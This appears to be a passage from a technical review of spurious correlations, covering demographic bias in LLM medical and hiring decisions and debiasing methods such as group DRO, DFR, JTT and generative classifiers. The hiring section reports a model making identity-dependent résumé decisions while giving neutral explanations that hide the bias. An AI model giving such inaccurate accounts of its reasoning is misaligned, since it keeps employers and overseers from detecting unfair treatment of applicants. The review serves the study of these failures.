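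MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported 7 to 9 percent more suggestions to manage at home. In the study, figures of that size refer to advice that changed in either direction. The shift towards managing at home averages 3.8 points over the nine alterations. (The study's own table gives an average of 4.6, which does not match its rows.)

Women fared worse on some measures. After the researchers added extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for female patients than for male ones. Even when the researchers removed all mention of gender, some differences remained between patients whom a model classified as female and those it classified as male. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness rather than a reliable effect of any one alteration. This seems right, because a shortcut would require a correlation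 in the training data, such as lower-case messages going with milder illness, and nobody has shown that one existed.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four similar models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of medical cases and concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style. It used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. This measure can mislead because the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends this in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.14 bits, while people who recommend it in 40% of cases and change a fifth of their answers, equally often in each direction, score 0.26 bits. The models' lower score could therefore come from giving nearly everyone the same answer.

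*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) changed the internal representations of three open models instead of the text. Altering the representation of gender changed predictions such as a patient's risk of depression, which is causal evidence that the models use that representation. *Hearsay* (2026) found that even when models receive no image, their diagnoses vary with the description of the patient's demographic group.

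### Names on job applications

In hiring, changing only the applicant's name gives a nearly ideal counterfactual pair. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) did this with 111 real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With simple prompts, the average gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants was close to zero. When the prompts included a real company's name, location and culture, gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. All these gaps favoured Black applicants, and similar but generally smaller gaps favoured women.

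Part of the increase may come from stricter selection. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, and a preference changes more outcomes when more decisions are close. If a name shifts an applicant's score by a fixed amount and scores follow a normal distribution, a 2-point gap at 87% acceptance becomes roughly 4 points at 40%. That leaves most of the 11 points unexplained, so the added context probably had its own effect. The preference persisted without the company's statements about diversity.

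Asking the three commercial models to reason first eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. This condition used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Race and gender never appeared in the reasoning. In a separate test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions about 63 résumés depending on the applicant's identity and gave neutral reasons each time, so an employer who read the explanations would not discover the bias.

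Removing names doesn't solve the problem either, because models also responded to membership of alumni groups from historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the internal activity v of four open models. They found the direction u, of length 1, that separates Black from White or male from female applicants, and the midpoint b between the two averages along it. They then applied

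edited activity = v − (v · u − b)u

This puts every applicant at the midpoint. All gaps fell below 2.5 points, including those caused by college affiliation, which supports the view that the models had inferred race from the college. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate with realistic prompts from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising one of two equally sized groups to the other's level moves the average by only half the gap, so the edit must also have changed how readily the model accepts applicants in general.

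*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The researchers suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias, but they did not test the cause, and their sample contains only one model from 2023. The reversal resembles the overcorrection for length in some newer reward models. The prompts named the company without describing its culture and allowed no reasoning, so a gap that was small in this test may be larger in a more realistic setting.

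Audits do not all find bias in the same direction. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one that found higher scores for women but lower ones for Black men, and another that found no significant effect of gender, caste or region in Indian interview transcripts. It also cites an audit in which the effects of ties and of a preference for one position in the order were as large as the demographic effects. All of this concerns simulated decisions, but real applicants have gone to court. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed a class action against Workday, which makes screening software, to proceed. The ruling does not establish discrimination.

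### When the attribute carries real information

An applicant's race has no bearing on whether they can do an IT job, so there is little reason to let a model use it. The choice is harder in medicine, where sex directly affects breast cancer risk and a model that ignored it would be worse for women. Yang and colleagues argue that a model should rely on an attribute exactly as much as its causal effect warrants.

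That aim is sensible but hard to achieve, because someone has to know the effect. Race often predicts disease indirectly, for example through income, and this link can change between places and over time. Measuring income or exposure directly would be safer where hospitals can do it. Where they can't, Yang and colleagues leave the choice to those who deploy the model.

Removing an attribute such as age from a model can also hurt the people the removal was meant to protect. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger patients have the same faint shadow on an X-ray, and 60 of the older but only 10 of the younger patients are ill. A clinic refers anyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. A model that uses age refers all the older patients and finds 60 of the 70 people who are ill. A model without age estimates everyone's risk at 35% and refers nobody. Both groups then have a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm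 rate of zero, so the error rates are equal, but the 60 ill older patients lose their referral.

Lowering the threshold to 30% would find all 70 ill patients but raise the number of unnecessary referrals from 40 to 130. A second test that detects the disease itself would be better, because it would supply the core feature that age stands in for. Publishing each group's error rates alongside the gap would let doctors see whether a correction helped one group or only harmed the other.

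The X-ray study found a trade-off between overall accuracy and the gap, but small losses in accuracy often came with large reductions in the gap. However, when recognising healthy X-rays, networks with smaller gaps were less evenly calibrated, meaning that the same predicted risk corresponded to different actual risks in different demographic groups. Some tension between these goals is unavoidable when disease rates differ between groups. For example, if a model detects 80% of ill people and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people in every group, a positive result is right 77% of the time in a group where 30% of people are ill, but only 47% of the time where 10% are.

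### Gaps without a shortcut

Error rates can differ between demographic groups even when a model does not use group membership. Suppose a sign on an X-ray means a 60% risk of disease and its absence means 20%, for old and young patients alike. The model estimates these risks correctly, and doctors act on anything above 50%. If half of the older patients have the sign, the model detects 75% of those who are ill. If a fifth of the younger patients have it, the model detects 43% of those who are ill. The 32-point gap comes from applying one threshold to groups in which the sign is unequally common. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also traces such differences to the shared decision threshold. Erasing age from this model would not narrow the gap, because the model does not use age. Separate thresholds could narrow it, but the clinic would then have to use patients'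 ages openly.

A shortage of data is another possible cause. Black patients account for only 5.4% of the Californian X-rays, so a network has fewer chances to learn how a disease looks in them. But a shortage doesn't easily explain the largest gaps, which were between age groups. Patients aged 80 to 100 supply 15.1% of the Boston images, and those aged 18 to 40 supply a similar 13.8%. A shortage of young patients with a particular disease could still matter, and adding more of them to the training data would test that.

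Biased labels are harder to detect, because researchers usually compute error rates from the same records that trained the model. If doctors missed the disease in one ill woman in five and recorded her as healthy, a model that copied the records perfectly would show no errors for either sex but would still miss a fifth of the ill women. Removing sex from the model's features or adding more records from the same doctors would not correct the labels. Later test results, or a second reading by doctors who don't know the patient's sex, could reveal the error.

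## Which repairs work, and what must they know in advance?

The most dependable repairs require someone to name the spurious feature and label it in at least some of the data. Many methods described as working without such labels still use them to choose settings, and they usually start from a network already trained on millions of other photographs. Generative classifiers can work without any such labels, but they are much slower to run.

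### Training with group labels

Ordinary training (ERM) lets a model accept errors on a small group in exchange for a better fit on a large one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the model f that minimises: maximum over groups g of (average loss of f on group g)

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images in Waterbirds, so they have little influence on ERM's average. Under group DRO they determine the whole objective whenever their loss is the highest. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q, trains on the weighted sum of the group losses, and updates the weights after each step:

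new q for group g ∝ old q × exp(η × current loss on g)

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) set η to 0.01. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other group's grows by 1% per step, or about 150-fold over 500 steps. This can put too much weight on a few noisy images early in training. When Yadav and colleagues left out an initial phase with equal weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 4.8 points.

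Group DRO also needs something to stop a large network from memorising its training data. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss on any group, which leaves Group DRO little to correct. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by stopping training early or by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual (10,000 times the default on Waterbirds). The table shows worst-group accuracy with standard training and with early stopping. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which words such as "never" are spuriously linked to contradiction.

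| Dataset | ERM, standard | Group DRO, standard | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping makes ERM much worse on the two image datasets, so it's fairer to compare the best ERM result with the best group DRO result in each row. Group DRO then gains 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, and loses between 1 and 4 points of average accuracy. (Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement under standard training, but their table puts it 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.)

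Small groups remain harder to generalise from. With the stronger weight penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group (56 images) was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest (3,498 images). Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by tuning. This adds about eight times as much to the smallest group's loss as to the largest group's.

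Last-layer retraining needs group labels for far fewer images. Developers train a network with ERM, then freeze everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score. They refit that layer on a small set in which every group is equally common. The background agrees with the label only half the time in this set, so relying on it doesn't improve the new layer's accuracy. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced this method as deep feature reweighting (DFR). *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy for DFR of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 74.6% and 42.2% for ERM.

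DFR can only work if the frozen layers already represent the core feature separately enough for the last layer to pick it out. A related problem affects concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts named by people and then predict the label from them. According to an abstract in the SCSL Workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2025), deleting a spurious concept after training isn't enough if the concepts are incomplete or entangled. For example, a "webbed feet" concept might also respond to water. The abstract's method, CBDebug, has an expert remove the spurious concept and then retrains the model on rebalanced data.

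### Finding the exceptions without labels

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a model's mistakes in place of group labels. It briefly trains a network with ERM, collects the training images the network misclassifies, and trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those images many times. Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped network classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly. If that group was the waterbirds on land, the network misclassified 52 of the 56. With 50 copies of each, the second training set would contain 2,600 images of misclassified waterbirds on land, about three-quarters of the number of landbirds on land (3,498).

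JTT's first network must learn the shortcut without memorising the exceptions. If it trains until it makes no mistakes, JTT has no examples to copy. Its mistakes can also come from wrong labels, and JTT would copy many of those examples too. If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, 48 images would be mislabelled, almost as many as there are images of waterbirds on land.

Several related methods share EIIL's assumption that the features ordinary training learns easily are spurious, an assumption that made EIIL fail on the digits whose core feature was colour. LfF, which Lin and colleagues tested on the coloured digits, focuses its main network's training on examples that a deliberately biased network fits poorly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to examples on which an ERM model does badly. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that an ERM network relies on most,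 then trains for one more pass.

### Labels used for tuning, and the pretrained backbone

JTT's developers have to choose how long to train the first network and how many copies to make. They usually pick the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. In their comparison, Yazdan Parast and colleagues list JTT and AFR as using group labels for validation, DFR as also training on those validation labels, and MaskTune as using none. Researchers don't always agree on which methods use group labels. The same comparison lists DISC, which needs a bank of named concepts, as using none, while Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, write that DISC uses them on Waterbirds.

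In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested repairs without this help. They chose settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data and trained every classifier from scratch. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 32.9%, barely above ERM's 32.2%, compared with 86.7% in the list by Yazdan Parast and colleagues. DFR scored 31.6%, compared with 92.9% in that list, but without group labels it could balance only the two kinds of bird, not the backgrounds. Because both the group labels and pretraining were missing, these drops don't show how much each matters.

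*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of the pretrained network, or backbone, more directly by comparing the same methods on two versions of CLIP, one built on a ResNet-50 and one on a vision transformer (ViT). Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT | CheXpert, ViT |
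|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.6 / 94.1 | 57.9 / 97.6 | 52.8 / 93.9 | 23.3 / 94.3 | 14.1 / 90.5 |
| JTT | 61.7 / 90.6 | 83.6 / 97.3 | 60.2 / 79.9 | 75.6 / 93.3 | 51.0 / 74.0 |
| DFR | 73.2 / 83.8 | 89.7 / 97.8 | 82.2 / 91.6 | 85.6 / 90.8 | 68.1 / 76.6 |
| Group DRO | 75.1 / 83.8 | 90.8 / 96.4 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 88.3 / 91.2 | 67.0 / 73.5 |

Switching JTT from the ResNet-50 to the ViT raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22 points. Keeping the ResNet-50 and switching from JTT to group DRO raised it by only 13, even though group DRO uses a group label for every training image. Group DRO also reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points with the ResNet-50, but by only about 1 with the ViT. A newer backbone is not enough by itself, though, since ERM did far worse on CelebA with the ViT than with the ResNet-50.

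The trade-off is much worse on the X-rays than on Waterbirds. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 14% to 67%, but average accuracy fell by 17 points. A hospital would need to know which patients the new errors affect before deciding whether to accept this trade-off.

### When there is more than one shortcut

Group labels cover only the features that someone has labelled. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, a set of car pictures they built in which both the background and a second object near the car are linked to the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues often increased reliance on the other. The team also found that ImageNet models use a watermark in Chinese characters as a cue for "carton", a shortcut that had gone unnoticed in one of the field's most widely used datasets.

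Rebalancing can create a correlation. Suppose that 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land have spread wings, and so do 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. Among landbirds, the share is 14% on each background. Overall, 14% of waterbirds also have spread wings, so wings don't help to predict the label. If training gives each group equal weight, the weighted share of waterbirds with spread wings rises to (80% + 10%) / 2 = 45%, while the share for landbirds stays at 14%. Spread wings become evidence for "waterbird" because of a coincidence in 56 pictures. Such coincidences are more likely in smaller groups.

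Similarly, penalising long answers in the reward-model correction described earlier made a chatbot more confident and less accurate. Checking only the feature that a method targets would miss this kind of failure.

### Classifying with a generative model

Generative classifiers avoid having to name the spurious feature by changing what the model learns. They learn P(x | y), the probability of the image given its label, and then apply Bayes' rule to get the probability of each label:

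P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

The classifier picks the label y with the largest P(x | y) × P(y), since P(x) is the same for every label. For images, Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model on labeled pictures. To classify a new picture, they add random noise to it and have the model estimate that noise once for each label. They repeat this with 100 samples of noise and choose the label with the lowest average error. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each start with a label token. They choose the label that makes the whole comment most probable.

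A generative classifier still learns the spurious feature. If we assume for simplicity that bird and background are independent once the label is known, their contributions to the score for "waterbird" can be added. A land background is 19 times as common with landbirds as with waterbirds, so it contributes −ln 19 = −2.9. If the bird's shape is 1,000 times as common among waterbirds, it contributes ln 1,000 = 6.9. The total is 4.0, so the model correctly labels a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier could reach the same weighting, but gradient starvation weakens the training signal for shape, whereas the generative model has to predict the whole picture, including the shape.

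Li and colleagues tested this explanation on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. In the ordinary classifier, the training signal from typical comments quickly vanished, while in the generative one it stayed about as strong as the signal from the exceptions. They also trained the same network in three ways. Training it to predict the label from the text gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training it to also predict the text without its label gave 35.4%, and training it to predict the text from the label gave 61.4%. The model therefore has to learn how the text depends on the label, because learning to model text is not enough by itself.

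The main comparison covers five datasets. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides, and its test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test images come from later years than its training images. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on data like the training data. The second is worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it is accuracy at the new hospital. For FMoW, the groups are regions of the world.

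| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | DFR without group labels | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
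| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 87.9 / 49.4 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier has the highest worst-group accuracy in every row, but its lead varies greatly. It beats the best baseline by 46.5 points on Waterbirds but by only 0.5 on CelebA, which is less than one picture if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set. On CivilComments it leads by 3.3 points, but its average accuracy is almost 11 points below ERM's.

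Li and colleagues found that on Waterbirds and FMoW, generative classifiers are more accurate than ordinary ones on both kinds of test but follow the same trend line. The Waterbirds result therefore also doesn't show effective robustness, the measure used earlier for CLIP. The generative classifiers lie above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy.

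The diffusion models were not trained entirely from scratch, because they work on a compressed version of each image, and the network that compresses it had been trained on other pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression fitted only to the dataset at hand, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. They conclude that the pretrained part has no consistent effect. That is fair across datasets, but on Waterbirds it may account for more than a third of the gain over ERM. Model size is a less likely explanation for the gain, since larger ordinary networks did no better.

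The approach should work best when the core feature varies little within each class. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative classifier that weights each independent feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. Take a core feature with mean +1 or −1 and standard deviation σ, and a cue of size B that agrees with the label 90% of the time. With unlimited data, their typical contributions to the score are

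core feature: 2 / σ²

cue: 2 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8²) = 4.4

B cancels out, so the classifier doesn't rely more on the cue when the cue is larger, unlike the margin-based classifiers that Puli and colleagues studied. With σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes 89 and easily outweighs the cue. With σ = 0.6, it contributes only 5.6, and the classifier is wrong on 37% of the examples where the cue points the wrong way, compared with 5% for a classifier that used only the core feature. In experiments with limited data, Li and colleagues found that linear discriminant analysis did better than logistic regression on the exceptions at σ = 0.15, but worse on both ordinary examples and exceptions at σ = 0.6.

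Speed is the main practical obstacle. With two labels and 100 noise samples, classifying one picture takes 200 passes through a large network instead of one pass through a smaller one. Li and colleagues say the method currently requires an impractical amount of computation.

### Making the missing pictures

If the training set lacks waterbirds on land, a developer can make some with an image generator. DDB, a method by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, starts from typical pictures and changes the bird but not the background, for example turning a landbird on land into a waterbird on land. It learns a new "word" for each class from 20 to 40 example pictures, finds the bird with a segmentation model, and uses Stable Diffusion to paint a bird of the other class in its place.

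Many of these edits fail. DDB discards an edited picture if the original ERM classifier still assigns it to the old class, or if the repainted region contributes too little to the prediction of the new class. It discarded 924 of about 2,400 pictures on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed with different objects, it discarded three quarters of the pictures in which a dog had been repainted as a cat. In some of the originals, the dog was too small to repaint or not visible at all.

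DDB reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds, 85.8% on CelebA and 81.2% on MetaShift. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. The method doesn't need group labels for training, but its developers tuned it for worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds result ranged from 89.9% to 93%, depending on whether they used 10, 20, 30 or 40 pictures to learn the new words. Yadav and colleagues report a lower figure for DDB on Waterbirds, 88.4%.

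Generated pictures can introduce new correlations. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, warn that a model may learn the biases and artefacts of the synthesis process. After pruning, for example, DDB adds about 769 waterbirds on land and 719 landbirds on water to the 4,795 original Waterbirds pictures. If retouching leaves a faint trace, a network could go by the background and reverse its answer whenever it detects the trace. This rule ignores the bird, yet it would be right on 96% of the enlarged training set and wrong on every real picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. DDB scores highly on real test pictures, so its network did not depend on this rule, but a developer who tested only on generated pictures would not notice if a network did.

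One precaution is to retouch pictures in every group, so that the trace this leaves no longer predicts the label. Yadav and colleagues come close to this by making four versions of every training picture with different backgrounds. They then train the network to represent versions of the same object alike, and finish with group DRO. Their method scored 92.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as the 92.3% they list for DFR, and 81.7% on MetaShift, compared with 72.8% for DFR. Without the alignment step, it scored 89.6% on Waterbirds, below the 91.6% they list for group DRO with no generated pictures, so adding varied backgrounds alone may not help.

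Nagano and colleagues instead tell the network which pixels to ignore. They compare each picture before and after editing, treat the pixels that changed as background, and add a penalty for any influence those pixels have on the score of the right label:

penalty = sum over edited pixels of (gradient of the label's score with respect to that pixel)²

This needs no manual labels, but it assumes that the editor did not change the object. If the editor also changes the bird, the penalty trains the network to ignore part of the core feature.

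Li, Nie and colleagues' method, SCGS, uses an ERM classifier's mistakes to decide which images to generate. It finds the region that led to each wrong answer, keeps it, and has Stable Diffusion redraw the rest of the picture to match the true label. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat because of a bed, SCGS generates more pictures of dogs with beds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds, and adding SCGS to JTT raised JTT's score from 86.4% to 88.3%. (For CelebA, the paper's text gives a gain of 9.7 points, but its table shows 24.0.) They found SCGS less effective on large datasets, where a few extra pictures hardly change the proportions.

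### Correcting CLIP

Contrastive feature recalibration (CFR; You et al.) adapts the idea of learning from mistakes to CLIP, training only the last part of the image encoder. It first trains that part with ERM and collects the pictures the model misclassifies. It then moves each of these pictures' representations towards the average for its own class and away from pictures of other classes. With the ViT backbone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.9% to 88.2%, close to group DRO's 90.8%, and average accuracy fell by less than a point. With the ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 76.9%, but average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 77.6%.

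Other corrections change nothing in the model and act when someone uses it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, choose among differently worded prompts, such as "a photo of a landbird". For each picture and wording, they calculate

separation = highest class score − lowest class score

The method keeps the wordings with the largest separation and averages their scores. Two earlier methods, ROBOSHOT and TIE*, need information about the spurious feature, which ROBOSHOT usually gets by asking a language model. The table gives averages over five CLIP-like models.

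| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | 36.7% | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| ROBOSHOT | 41.5% | 71.4% | 79.5% |
| TIE* | 38.4% | 84.3% | 69.8% |
| SAGE | 44.9% | 88.9% | 80.6% |

SAGE improves both measures on average, though on Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy for one of the five models, ALIGN, from 50.0% to 47.0%. The theoretical case for it is weak. With two classes, a large separation means only that the model is confident, and the background can be the reason. The theorem by Ye and colleagues describes a bias so strong that the right label gets almost no probability. That would produce a large separation, but their method treats a small separation as the sign of bias.

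The zero-shot baseline matters more than any of these corrections. Ye and colleagues report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 27.6% for CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, while Rubinstein and colleagues measured 83.6% for a model of the same name. The most likely cause is different prompts or class names. A developer might therefore gain more from testing other class descriptions on a few labelled images than from adopting a debiasing method.

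### Repairs for language models

With language models, outside knowledge can also come from people describing an unwanted feature in words or looking for it inside the model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked inside the model. They trained a classifier on a small language model's representations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession fitted the labels equally well, so the training data could not show which one the classifier should use. The researchers then split the representations into components with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Dreyer and colleagues used on CLIP. A person supplied the missing information by judging which of the influential components concerned gender. After the researchers switched those off and retrained the classifier, it did almost as well on a balanced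 test as one trained on balanced data.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues in 2025, applies the same idea during training. The researchers find directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to an unwanted concept and remove them at every step of fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. The finished model then runs without any edits to its activity. They tested the method on tasks that included multiple-choice questions with a planted cue that always agreed with the right answer. Like the edit Karvonen and Marks used on hiring decisions, the method depends on finding directions that carry the unwanted concept and little else.

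Inoculation prompting needs only a one-sentence instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add this instruction to the fine-tuning data, then leave it out when people use the model. In one test, they linked mentions of ambience to higher ratings in the restaurant reviews used for training, and the instruction told the model to rely on that link. Models trained this way relied on the link less once the instruction was removed.

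The gradient in the earlier logistic-regression example suggests why. The pressure to make an answer more likely is proportional to 1 minus its current probability. If the instruction raises the probability of the answer that follows the cue from 5% to 90%, the pressure falls from 0.95 to 0.10, so the model has less to learn. But the model may still follow the cue when a user's prompt resembles the instruction, and the developer has to know about the correlation to describe it.

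When the unwanted feature is the order of the answer options, developers can remove it from the input with set-based prompting, but the unfamiliar format can lower accuracy. According to another abstract from the SCSL Workshop, fine-tuning on this format improved accuracy and made models less sensitive to the order, including on two question sets they were not fine-tuned on.

### Correlations that nobody has named

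The table compares the image methods on Waterbirds. Each cell shows the change from ordinary training, or from plain zero-shot use for SAGE.

| Method | What someone must supply | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training image | 60.0% → 86.0% | 97.3% → 93.2% |
| DFR | Groups for a smaller set | 74.6% → 92.9% | 90.2% → 93.3% |
| DDB | Groups for tuning and a word for the object | 74.6% → 93.0% | 90.2% → 93.6% |
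| JTT | Groups for tuning | 74.6% → 86.7% | 90.2% → 93.3% |
| CFR on CLIP's ViT | No groups for training | 57.9% → 88.2% | 97.6% → 96.8% |
| SAGE | A list of prompts | 36.7% → 44.9% | 84.1% → 88.9% |
| Generative classifier | No groups at all | 32.2% → 79.4% | 88.8% → 96.8% |

The gains are not directly comparable because the starting scores range from 32% to 75%. Researchers also measured every gain on a correlation they had identified in advance, because they must know the groups to calculate worst-group accuracy. Even methods that use no group labels have therefore only been shown to work on known shortcuts.

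Tests on data from a new place or time come closer to the problem of unnamed correlations. The hospitals in Camelyon17 may differ in how they stain slides, how they collect samples, or in some other way. JTT and LfF, which are meant to find such problems by themselves, scored about 12 points below ERM at the new hospital, but about 4 points above it on FMoW. The generative classifier beat ERM by 12.5 points on Camelyon17 and 8.3 on FMoW. This is the best evidence here for a repair that works without a named feature, though it comes from one study and the Camelyon17 results are noisy.

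For vision-language models, the closest equivalent is the fine-tuning on SpuriVerse described earlier, which helped the model resist shortcuts it had not seen but made it worse on ordinary questions.
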